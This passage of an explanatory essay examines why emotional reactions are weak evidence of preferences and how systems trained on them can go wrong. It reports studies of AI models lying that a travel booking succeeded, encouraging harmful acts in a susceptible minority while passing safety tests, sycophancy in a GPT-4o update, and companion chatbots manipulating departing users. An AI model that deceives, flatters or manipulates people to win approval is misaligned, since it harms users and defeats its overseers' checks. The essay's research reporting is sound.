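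Later systems mostly refine the timing of the reward. *EIBench* (2026) and *MICA* (2026) reward individual replies, so that a model can learn which part of a conversation helped. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) describes a conversation in which the RLVER model endorsed a simulated user's hostile view of a conflict, and the user's score fell to 10. A newly trained model brought it to 98 by acknowledging the user's creative work and need for recognition. This is a single example chosen to show the new method's advantage, but it does show that simulated users don't always reward agreement, although a real user might have enjoyed hearing that she was right.

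### What real users type and click

Recent systems that learn from real users tend to rely on behaviour rather than facial expressions. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* tracked 59 online workers' mouse movements and, through their webcams, where they looked while using a chatbot. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 55% to 64%. The webcams measured attention, so the result doesn't depend on reading emotions.

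*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses a signal closer to emotion, the "Love" reactions that users can attach to a chatbot's messages. Users click them deliberately, but to express a feeling rather than a considered comparison. A reward model trained on these reactions predicted their frequency across ten updates of the chatbot with a correlation of 0.95. According to the paper, the model mainly captures positive tone and needs separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

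Unlike a scowl, a user's next message can reveal both that she is dissatisfied and why. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains models on such follow-ups. Follow-ups unrelated to the model's answer produced almost no training signal, so the method has some protection against learning from reactions to something else.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, already trains its model on paying customers' reactions. Daily Dose of Data Science reports that the company turns signals such as dissatisfied follow-up messages into rewards, and can release an updated model as often as every five hours. In Cursor's tests on live users, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Users might have been happier or might have given up complaining, but the model's edits also became 2.28% more likely to stay in their code, which supports the first explanation. Cursor warns that a model trained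 this way can exploit any flaw in how the company converts reactions into rewards. For instance, it could reduce complaints by avoiding difficult tasks.

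## Why an emotional reaction is weak evidence of a preference

A system that infers what people want from their smiles or "Love" clicks can go wrong in two ways. A person's expression may not match her emotion, as when an angry person doesn't scowl, and her emotion may not match her preference. Even a perfect emotion detector would solve only the first problem, because people can want things they don't enjoy or enjoy things they would rather not have.

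### Feelings and preferences

A woman with a bad knee may dread physiotherapy, grimace through every session and still book the next one. A machine that tried to spare her discomfort would cancel appointments she wants to keep. A camera might detect her discomfort correctly, but her preference depends on what she thinks the exercises will do for her knee. People also care about things other than how they feel. *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* describes a wish for humanity to fulfil its potential, which the mere feeling of having done so wouldn't satisfy.

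People can also be wrong about how they will feel. Someone who expects to hate a party may go anyway and laugh all evening. Her laughter is better evidence of which parties she enjoys than her prediction was. But someone who buys a bigger house may be delighted on moving day and indifferent a month later, so a system that recorded her face on moving day would overestimate how much she enjoys the house in the long run.

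Neuroscientists distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from a kind of wanting closer to craving. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, calls this wanting "incentive salience" and links it to the brain's dopamine systems. Wanting and liking usually, but not always, go together. Rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet rewards and eat more, yet *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that changing dopamine doesn't reliably change how much animals or people like a reward. Addiction is the clearest human case. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* describes addicts who strongly want a drug long after it has stopped giving them pleasure.

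Edmund Rolls, another neuroscientist, doubts that craving and pleasure are so separate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* explains his theory that the same specification of a goal accounts for both the effort to reach it and the emotion on getting it. Even if he is right, a considered preference can differ from both craving and pleasure. For example, many smokers crave and enjoy cigarettes but want to quit.

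Researchers can use social media to test how far people's feelings and preferences diverge in everyday life. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users. Twitter's algorithm chose one set by predicting what the user would reply to, share or linger on. The other set was the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

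The algorithm's tweets made people angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and slightly happier, by 0.12, but increased their wish to see such tweets by only 0.06. For political tweets, anger rose by 0.37 and the wish to see more fell by 0.18. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger fell and happiness rose. People's feelings therefore contained some information about their preferences, but a system that treated every strong reaction as approval would have counted anger at political tweets as a wish to see more of them.

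### What an observer can infer from a smile

People infer one another's wishes from emotional reactions all the time, and psychologists have modelled how they do it. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, call this kind of reasoning affective cognition. In their model, an observer assumes that an outcome *o*, together with a person's beliefs *b* and desires *d*, causes an emotion *e*, which in turn causes an expression *x*. The observer sees only the outcome and the expression, and works backwards:

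$$P(b,d \mid x,o) \propto P(b,d)\sum_{e} P(x \mid e)\,P(e \mid b,d,o)$$

The observer starts with how plausible each combination of belief and desire was before she saw the face. She then asks how likely that combination was to produce each emotion, and how likely each emotion was to produce the face she saw. She sums over the emotions because she never sees the emotion itself.

What people can infer from an emotional reaction depends largely on the situation. In one experiment that Ong and colleagues describe, a character puts white powder in her colleague's coffee, and he either lives or dies. If she looks surprised when he dies, she probably thought the powder was sugar, but if she looks surprised when he survives, she probably thought it was poison. A model based on this kind of inference closely matched participants' conclusions about the characters' beliefs and desires.

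An emotional reaction can also depend on what the person expected. When participants judged how gamblers felt, they considered both the amount won and how it compared with what the gamblers could have expected. If this is how people really feel, someone who wins $10 after expecting nothing may smile more than someone who wins $50 after expecting $100. A machine that compared their smiles might infer that people prefer $10 to $50. It could also get more smiles by lowering people's expectations than by doing better work.

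Social motives also make it harder to infer a preference from an emotion. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, studied how observers predict the emotions of players in a game show. Two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it; if only one steals, that player takes everything; if both steal, neither gets anything. To explain observers' predictions of 20 emotions, a model had to include players' concern for fairness and for their reputation as well as their desire for money. A player who steals and wins may feel guilty even though she got the money she wanted.

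These models describe what observers believe about emotions, and Houlihan and colleagues did not test whether those beliefs were correct. People also do not always combine the evidence as the formula does. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* tested Ong and colleagues' way of combining a face with a situation, and found that how much people combined the two varied with the emotion and the observer. The formula is still a useful guide to what a machine would need to know.

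Suppose a household robot brings a man a cup of tea, and he smiles. All of these explanations fit:

| What he wanted | What he expected | Why he smiled |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | Tea | He was pleased to get it |
| Coffee | The robot to drop the cup | He was relieved |
| Coffee | Coffee | A guest was watching, and he didn't want to seem rude |
| Nothing | Nothing | A robot with a teacup looked funny |

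Only the man in the first row wanted tea. The formula can account for relief and amusement, because both are emotions, but not for the guest's politeness, because it assumes that the expression depends only on the emotion. To include politeness, the robot would have to replace *P*(*x* | *e*) with *P*(*x* | *e*, *m*), where *m* is the social motive, and estimate the motive as well. It would learn much more by asking the man what he wanted to drink.

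### Three smiles

A developer could skip all this and simply measure how often people smile at things they like. Suppose people smile 70% of the time when they like what a robot has done and 40% of the time when they dislike it, out of politeness or for some other reason. The developer wrongly assumes that the rates are 90% and 10%. The robot starts with no idea whether a person likes how it has arranged her kitchen, and she smiles on three occasions. Each smile multiplies the odds that she likes it by the ratio of the two rates, so the correct odds and the robot's odds are

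$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.4}\right)^3 \approx 5.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^3 = 729$$

After three smiles, the robot is 99.9% confident, but the smiles justify only 84%. Its confidence implies that it will be wrong in about one in 730 such cases, but it is actually wrong in about one in six. She would have to smile 12 times in a row to justify that much confidence.

The robot is right that she probably likes the arrangement, but its overconfidence could affect what it does next. At 84% confidence, it might check with her before rearranging the other rooms, while at 99.9% it has little reason to.

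With enough independent observations, the robot will reach the right answer even though the developer's numbers are wrong. Under those numbers, a smile and the absence of a smile are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, so the robot eventually infers that people like whatever they smile at more than half the time. This rule works here because the true rates, 70% and 40%, are on either side of half.

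For some people, however, more observations make the mistake worse. Suppose some people smile 60% of the time whatever they think, perhaps because they are polite to anyone who helps them. Over 20 occasions, one of them will typically smile 12 times. The robot will then be 99.98% sure that she likes the arrangement, but the right answer is still 50% because her smiles are no evidence either way. If another group smiled only 40% of the time whatever they thought, the robot would become equally sure that they disliked everything it did.

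Smiles may also share a cause. Someone in a good mood may smile at breakfast, lunch and dinner, so the second and third smiles add little evidence beyond the first. The next table gives the confidence that three smiles would justify under different assumptions. The robot's confidence is 99.9% in every row.

| How people smile | Justified confidence after three smiles |
|---|---|
| Each smile is independent, at the 70% and 40% rates | 84% |
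| The same, but one person in five smiles 60% of the time regardless | 77% |
| Half the time, the first reaction carries over to the other two occasions | 69% |
| Both complications at once | 65% |
| The first reaction always carries over | 64% |

Video makes it especially easy to count the same evidence repeatedly. If a camera records 30 frames a second and the software treats each frame as a new observation, a one-second smile counts as 30 smiles.

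### When the model of the person is wrong

The robot's mistake is an example of misspecification, a mismatch between how a learning system assumes people behave and how they actually behave. Researchers have studied it mostly in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from their actions.

The robot can't learn the true rates just by watching people, however long it watches. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour is compatible with any set of preferences, given a suitable theory of how the person turns preferences into actions. Similarly, if a woman smiles at 70% of the robot's tidy shelves and 40% of its messy ones, she may like tidy shelves and smile more often at what she likes, or like messy shelves and smile more often at what she dislikes.

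Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple theories won't rule out the second explanation, absurd as it sounds, because it is about as simple as the first. People reject it because they already assume something about what others want. Developers have to build in a similar assumption. The researchers who paid viewers according to a simulated taxi's earnings, for example, assumed that the viewers wanted the taxi to do well.

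Once a system has some such assumption, how accurate must the rest of its model be? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer. In the worst case, a model can be as close as one likes to a person's real behaviour and still lead to a very large error about her goals. But to prove this, they had to construct a person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions the system happens to observe. Under a condition that excludes such cases, they proved that

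$$\text{expected squared error in the goals} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{error in the model of the person}$$

where *c* is a constant that is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on goals. The condition roughly means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never leads her to choose vanilla. If it holds, improving the model reduces the largest error that the system can make on average.

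Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are less hopeful. They studied three standard models of behaviour and found that the one that assumes people act perfectly tolerates no error. The other two tolerate some kinds of error, but not even a tiny one about how much people discount future rewards. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' result, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data point to a single set of goals and average over many possible data sets, whereas Skalse and Abate allow many goals to fit the same behaviour and consider the worst case. Hong and colleagues' result therefore offers some reassurance to a developer who needs a robot to be right most of the time, but not to one who needs a guarantee.

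In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrong assumptions about how people are irrational harmed the inference of their goals far more than the irrationality itself did. Some irrational behaviour even made goals easier to infer, as long as the system modelled the type of irrationality correctly. Similarly, in the smile example, people's habit of smiling at things they dislike makes the robot less certain of their preferences, but the robot is overconfident because the developer doesn't know about the habit.

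A system can also be wrong about what else a person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who picks a product in flashy packaging because she has no way to judge the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't realise this will learn that she values flashy packaging. Smiles raise the same problem whenever someone isn't free to frown. If a waiter has to smile at rude customers, a robot that thinks he chose to smile will learn that he likes them.

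Nearly all of this research concerns actions that people take to reach a goal, such as steering a car towards a destination. People often smile without pursuing any goal the machine is meant to learn about, so a model of smiling is likely to be less accurate than a model of driving.

### What happens when a machine earns reward for smiles

So far the robot has only watched people. If developers reward it when people smile, it will also learn to make them smile, and those smiles may be only weakly related to what people want.

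In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using that happiness as the reward for more intelligent machines. The AI safety researcher Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that this objection assumes a machine that could control the galaxy but couldn't tell a smiley face from a human one.

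That is a fair reply to the claim that the machine would be confused, but Yudkowsky argues in *Magical Categories* that the machine could recognize the difference and still count both as smiles, because its training examples didn't rule that out. He adds that even a machine with exactly the right concept of a human smile could best achieve its goal by forcing people's faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard later withdrew the proposal in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) for a related reason, that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy.

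A LessWrong comment, *Another response is "The AI paralyzes your face into smiling."*, calls it speculative to assume that a machine trained this way would care about smiles themselves, since training might instead give it goals that only resemble the reward. This is a serious objection to predictions about superintelligent machines, but the basic problem arises whenever a developer picks the highest-scoring output, even if the machine has no goals.

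*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a numerical example that fits a chatbot well. The reward depends 60% on a reply's true quality and 40% on something irrelevant, in this case how much the reply makes people smile. The labels for the replies are illustrative.

| Reply | How often the chatbot gives it at first | True quality | Smiles | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
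| Good advice | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Passable advice | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| A joke that avoids the question | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the reward correlates strongly with true quality across the chatbot's replies (0.88), because the joke is too rare to lower the correlation much. But a chatbot that learns to give only the reply with the highest reward will always tell the joke, and average quality will fall from 0.74 to 0.40. A developer who tested the reward on ordinary replies would have had almost no warning of this drop.

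Gentle optimisation might still have helped by shifting the chatbot from passable to good advice. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as optimisation gets stronger. If optimising for the proxy first improves quality and then reduces it, optimising harder won't reverse the decline.

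Optimising for smiles also changes how well they indicate a preference. The rates of 70% and 40% applied to a robot that wasn't optimised to make people smile. If the robot finds a joke that makes 95% of people smile whether or not they like their kitchens, a smile is no longer evidence that someone likes their kitchen.

### How weak signals can still help

A robot that used the true rates would still gain some information from every smile. At those rates, about four independent smiles are as informative as one direct answer that is right 90% of the time.

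Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, tested how heavily a machine should rely on a noisy signal. They trained a simulated robot arm to move an object around obstacles, and added to its ordinary reward an estimate of whether a human observer had noticed a mistake. The estimate was based on EEG recordings of people who had watched a robot in an earlier experiment. The arm succeeded 22% of the time without this signal, 37% with a moderate weight on it, and 14% with the heaviest weight. The heaviest weight also led to the fewest collisions, perhaps because the arm had become too cautious to finish the task. Results varied so much between runs that the exact figures mean little, but the pattern fits a signal that is useful but can also mislead.

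A system can protect itself by allowing for the possibility that it has misunderstood the person. Suppose the robot knows the true rates for most people but thinks there is a 10% chance that this woman is the reverse, and smiles mostly when she is uncomfortable. After *n* smiles in a row, the odds that she likes the kitchen are

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.7^n + 0.1 \times 0.4^n}{0.9 \times 0.4^n + 0.1 \times 0.7^n}$$

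Three smiles now make the robot 77% certain, and more smiles can never raise that above 90%. To become more certain it needs a different kind of evidence, so it has a lasting reason to ask her. Her answers would also show how her smiles relate to her preferences, which would make her later smiles more useful.

Researchers are building systems along these lines. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that detects when it can't explain a person's input, then clarifies it by asking her to choose between options. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against a set of plausible rewards, so that it can't do well by exploiting the flaws of just one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses people's feedback to correct a flawed reward, and proves that, under its assumptions, the resulting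 policy won't be worse than the one the developers started with.

These methods work only if the true explanation is among those the system considers. If the robot has ruled out polite smiles, it will never infer that a smile is polite, however many it sees. Developers therefore have to compare smiles with what people say they want after some thought, separately for different groups and situations. They have to repeat the comparison after training, because training may have changed what the smiles mean.

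People also have to be able to correct the system, so they have to notice when something is wrong. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on the approval of simulated users, some of whom wanted to book travel. The booking tool always failed, but the users couldn't see that, and they tended to give bad feedback when the model reported the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. A correction button wouldn't have helped, because a user who believes she has a ticket has no reason to press it until she tries to travel.

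## Does manipulation require reading emotions correctly?

The chatbot that learned to lie about bookings did so by trial and error, without working out how its simulated users felt. Poor emotion recognition may therefore do little to protect people from manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it.

Suppose a company wants to keep people on its app. It could try to diagnose each user's state, for instance that she is lonely, and send a message that tends to keep lonely people from leaving. If *x* is everything the company observes about her, *e* is her emotional state and *m* is the message, the chance that she stays is

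$$P(\text{stays} \mid m, x) = \sum_e P(\text{stays} \mid m, e)\,P(e \mid x)$$

as long as *x* matters only through *e*. The last factor is an emotion inference, and if the company gets it badly wrong, it will often pick the wrong message.

The company could instead send different messages to different people and count how many stay after each one, which estimates the left-hand side directly, without any data on loneliness. If 10% of people stay after one message and 12% after another, a test with about 4,000 people per message will usually detect the difference. An app with millions of users can easily run a test that size.

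The scientific case against emotion recognition is a reason to worry less about manipulation that relies on diagnosing emotions, but it hardly affects manipulation by trial and error. It does mean that if scowls barely predict what a user will do next, an algorithm can't learn much from them, even if it never labels them "angry." But it can learn from other things, such as the time of day or the user's last message, or it can find one message that works on most people.

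Diagnosis doesn't always have to be accurate to pay, either. Suppose a tailored message gains *g* over a generic one when the diagnosis is right and loses *l* when it is wrong. The tailored message is better on average if the probability *p* that the diagnosis is right satisfies

$$p > \frac{l}{g + l}$$

If a generic message persuades 2% of everyone, and a message about loneliness persuades 4% of lonely people and 1% of others, the company will persuade more people by sending the second message to anyone with more than a one-in-three chance of being lonely. If the second message worked as well as the generic one on people who aren't lonely, *l* would be zero, and even a slight chance that someone is lonely would be enough to favor it.

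### Facebook's experiment and the leaked document

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment on 689,003 people in which Facebook hid some emotional posts from users' news feeds for a week in January 2012. Software classified the posts by looking for positive and negative words. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in people's own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. Posts averaged about 40 words, so the drop amounts to one fewer positive word in every 25 posts. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations.

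Effects this small might add up across a whole social network, but they aren't evidence that Facebook could control any one person's mood. The researchers counted words rather than asking people how they felt, and someone whose friends seem less cheerful may write less cheerfully just to fit in. The experiment also didn't test emotional targeting, because Facebook didn't diagnose anyone's mood before deciding what to hide.

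The ethical objection doesn't depend on the size of the effect. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, wrote that Facebook's data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

A Facebook document leaked in 2017 came closer to describing diagnosis of users' emotions. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, the 23-page document stated that Facebook could tell when users as young as 14 felt "worthless" or "insecure" from what they posted and whom they interacted with, and described how advertisers could reach them when they needed "a confidence boost." Facebook had prepared the document for a major Australian bank and later apologised, as VICE's *Facebook has to keep apologizing for its business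 model* reports.

Facebook told BuzzFeed News that it had never used the analysis to target advertisements, and that the data were anonymous and aggregated. The document is evidence that someone at Facebook thought advertisers would want such information, but not that the labels were accurate or that the advertisements would have worked. Such targeting could still plausibly do harm. Mackenzie, who directed a charity that works on money and mental health, points out in *Is Facebook tipping-off advertisers about your mental health?* that most people spend more when they feel low. A teenager's posts may also reveal much more about her feelings than her face does, especially if she writes that she feels useless.

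### Do personalised messages persuade better?

Experiments on personalised messages give mixed results. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues, in which ChatGPT wrote messages to match people's psychological profiles. These messages influenced people more than generic ones did, including in how much they were willing to pay or donate.

The largest test found a much smaller benefit from personalisation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which language models tried to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in the UK. Personalising the arguments moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average on a 100-point scale, and by less than one point in every individual test. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence did more, raising the average effect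 from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

The models in these experiments received participants' stated opinions and their explanations, and some also received details such as age and party. If accurate information adds so little, a guess based on someone's face will probably add less. The comparison isn't exact, because a person's mood during the conversation might be more useful to a persuader than her age or politics.

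Wrong guesses can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one study, while appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. So *l* isn't always zero, and a persuader who is unsure about someone may do better with a generic message.

A persuader doesn't need to see someone's face or hear their voice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than expert humans in typed conversations.

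*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to emotional diagnosis. Twenty-four people each wore a virtual-reality headset and had four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of them, the chatbot received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied while they listened and replied. It was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. Participants knew nothing about this until halfway through.

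Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with the data and 12 of 46 without. These differences are large but come from very few people.

These results don't show that the chatbot read anyone correctly, as Wei and colleagues warn. Removing the data also removed the instructions to infer a person's state and adapt to it, so the instructions may explain some of the difference. The chatbot with the data also asked fewer questions, so it may simply have sounded more confident. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% of the other replies.

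A better test would give the chatbot the same instructions in every conversation, but sometimes feed it another participant's heartbeat. If the chatbot were just as persuasive with the wrong heartbeat, accurate reading would not explain its persuasiveness.

### Learning which replies work

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a form of trial and error on real people. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive, more than five times the gain from personalisation. The gain for leading commercial models was only 0.63 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

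This procedure didn't require emotion labels. It also wasn't necessarily manipulative, since the chosen replies from open-source models contained more factual claims, and people can reasonably change their minds when they learn new facts. However, a model rewarded for changing minds gets the same reward whether it persuades with a good argument or a falsehood, and the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

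The experiments by Williams and colleagues, who trained the booking chatbot, show how such a reward could lead to worse behaviour. In another of their settings, simulated users talked to a chatbot as they might to a therapist. Some approved of replies that encouraged them to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, while the others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them while behaving properly with almost everyone else.

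A model earns the highest reward by telling the two groups apart, because encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the 98% and encouraging nobody would lose the approval of the 2%. In the main version of the experiment, the susceptible users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The researchers got similar results without telling the model that anyone was gullible.

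Through trial and error, the model therefore learned to detect whatever distinguished people who rewarded harmful advice, which need not match loneliness, sadness or any other state that psychologists study. The model might exploit lonely people even if its developer had shown that it couldn't recognise loneliness.

Ordinary safety tests didn't detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored no differently on toxicity and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) than it had before training. Its behaviour changed little even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips instead of lying to them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

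All the users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice, so the results can't show how many real people would. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough. The 2% result supports them if a real chatbot receives enough ratings from such people to learn from.

OpenAI had a similar but less extreme problem with real users. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

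Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing it three days later. The users' approval was a poor safeguard because OpenAI had used the same kind of signal in training, and asking people whether they approve of a model won't reveal flattery if they like being flattered.

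The update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of training on ratings. But Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks it is risky to train on thumbs-up data at all.

Sycophancy may also affect people's enjoyment more than their opinions. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 people in the UK, most of whom had a spoken conversation of up to 12 minutes with GPT-4o about feminism. When the researchers told the model to hold a position, people's opinions moved towards it. Almost all the conversations were sycophantic, and sycophancy affected how people experienced them, but it was not associated with changes of opinion.

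That is weak evidence that flattery is harmless, because if nearly every conversation contains it, few conversations without it are available for comparison. OpenAI was also concerned about impulsive actions and emotional reliance, which a survey of opinions about feminism wouldn't detect.

### When users say goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and many earn more when people use them for longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps responded when a user tried to leave. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, produced none.

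The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 people who had talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes. The table shows what they did after the chatbot answered their goodbye.

| The chatbot's reply | Further messages (average) | Further time (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Begs her to stay because it exists only for her | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Complains that she is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
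| Objects that she hasn't given it an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Pretends to grab her arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Mentions one more thing it wants to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

Everyone in the same group received the same reply, however they felt. An app that used this tactic would only have to detect a goodbye, which is much easier than detecting loneliness.

De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as a boost of up to 14 times, but that multiple is large because people who received a polite farewell sent almost no further messages. The extra time was about 80 seconds. Participants also said goodbye when the researchers told them to, so many may have had no pressing reason to leave, and it would be natural in any conversation to ask what the "one more thing" is. Still, the extra time doesn't seem to reflect enjoyment. In a follow-up experiment, people who received the "one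 more thing" reply were more curious than those who received an ordinary farewell, but the two groups didn't differ in how much they expected to enjoy continuing.

The audit doesn't show why the apps respond this way. Their developers may have trained them to keep people talking, or the models may be imitating clingy characters from fiction. Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, shows that companion apps don't have to respond this way.

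Delaying a user's goodbye by a minute does not show that an app is addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

Averages can also hide severe cases. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most of them shared parts of their chats. Some companions begged for love or pressed unwanted sexual interactions on users, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The sample is too small and too dependent on volunteers from online communities to show how common such behavior is.

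The tactics that sound most manipulative aren't necessarily the most effective. When De Freitas and colleagues showed the replies to another group, the begging and arm-grabbing replies made people much more inclined to stop using the app. The "one more thing" reply, which had kept people talking longest, did not. A company that tested replies and kept whatever worked might settle on a tactic that few users would complain about.

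Google DeepMind found a similar mismatch in the largest recent evaluation of manipulation, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026). The study included 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India, many of whom typed messages to Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or food supplements. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal of changing these people's minds. For some participants, they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency.

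In the policy conversations, these instructions raised the share of replies containing such tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make the model significantly more effective at changing beliefs or behaviour. (They did help on some measures in the other two subjects.) Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with *less* change of belief, which may be because they put people off or because the model used them when people were already resisting. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), a study of 360 people deciding whether to donate to charity, suggests that chatbots might increase compliance by making people feel bad. To find out whether a chatbot manipulates people, developers therefore have to measure what people do as well as look for emotional language.

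### Harm from wrong readings

A system that misreads people can harm them without influencing their beliefs. Tutoring software that mistakes a student's concentration for frustration might replace a hard exercise with an easy one just as she is about to solve it. A wellbeing app might keep offering breathing exercises to an employee whose real problem is too much work.

People may also change their behaviour because they believe a machine is reading their emotions. Visitors to the Amsterdam museum seem to have made their expressions clearer when they heard that their faces would count. Call-centre workers who think software is checking whether they sound happy have a reason to sound happy on every call, even if the software is no more accurate than guessing.

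This gives employers influence that depends on the software's reputation rather than its accuracy. It also makes the readings less useful, because contented and miserable workers will sound equally cheerful.

Telling people about the software may not help them resist it. In the virtual-reality experiment, participants rated the chatbot as much less persuasive after they learned about the sensors, but there was no similar drop in how far their opinions moved. The disclosure always came halfway through, so the lower ratings might have had another cause, such as tiredness. One participant told Wei and colleagues that she or he knew about the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing" with them.

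### Detecting distress

Inferring emotions could let a company exploit a vulnerable person, but it could also help protect her. An AI companion that recognised a user's despair could stop a role-play and suggest someone to call, and a shop could stop advertising to people who seem to be spending because they feel low.

Protecting people may depend more on reading their emotions accurately than manipulating them does. An app detects within seconds whether a message kept someone from leaving, so it can try a different message on the next person. But it may never get data on whether a message kept someone safe, and no responsible developer would test harmful replies on suicidal people.

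Serious distress is also rare, which creates the same base-rate problem as anger in job interviews. Suppose 1% of users are in serious distress, and a system detects 80% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it would flag 80 people in distress and 495 who were not, so about 14% of its warnings would be right. It would also miss the other 20 people in distress.

Whether that is good enough depends on how the warning is acted on. By the rule for tailored messages, a response is worthwhile if its benefit to a person in distress is more than about six times its harm to someone who isn't. Asking whether the user is all right or showing her a helpline number probably meets that standard. Calling the police or telling her employer might not, since a false alarm could do serious damage.

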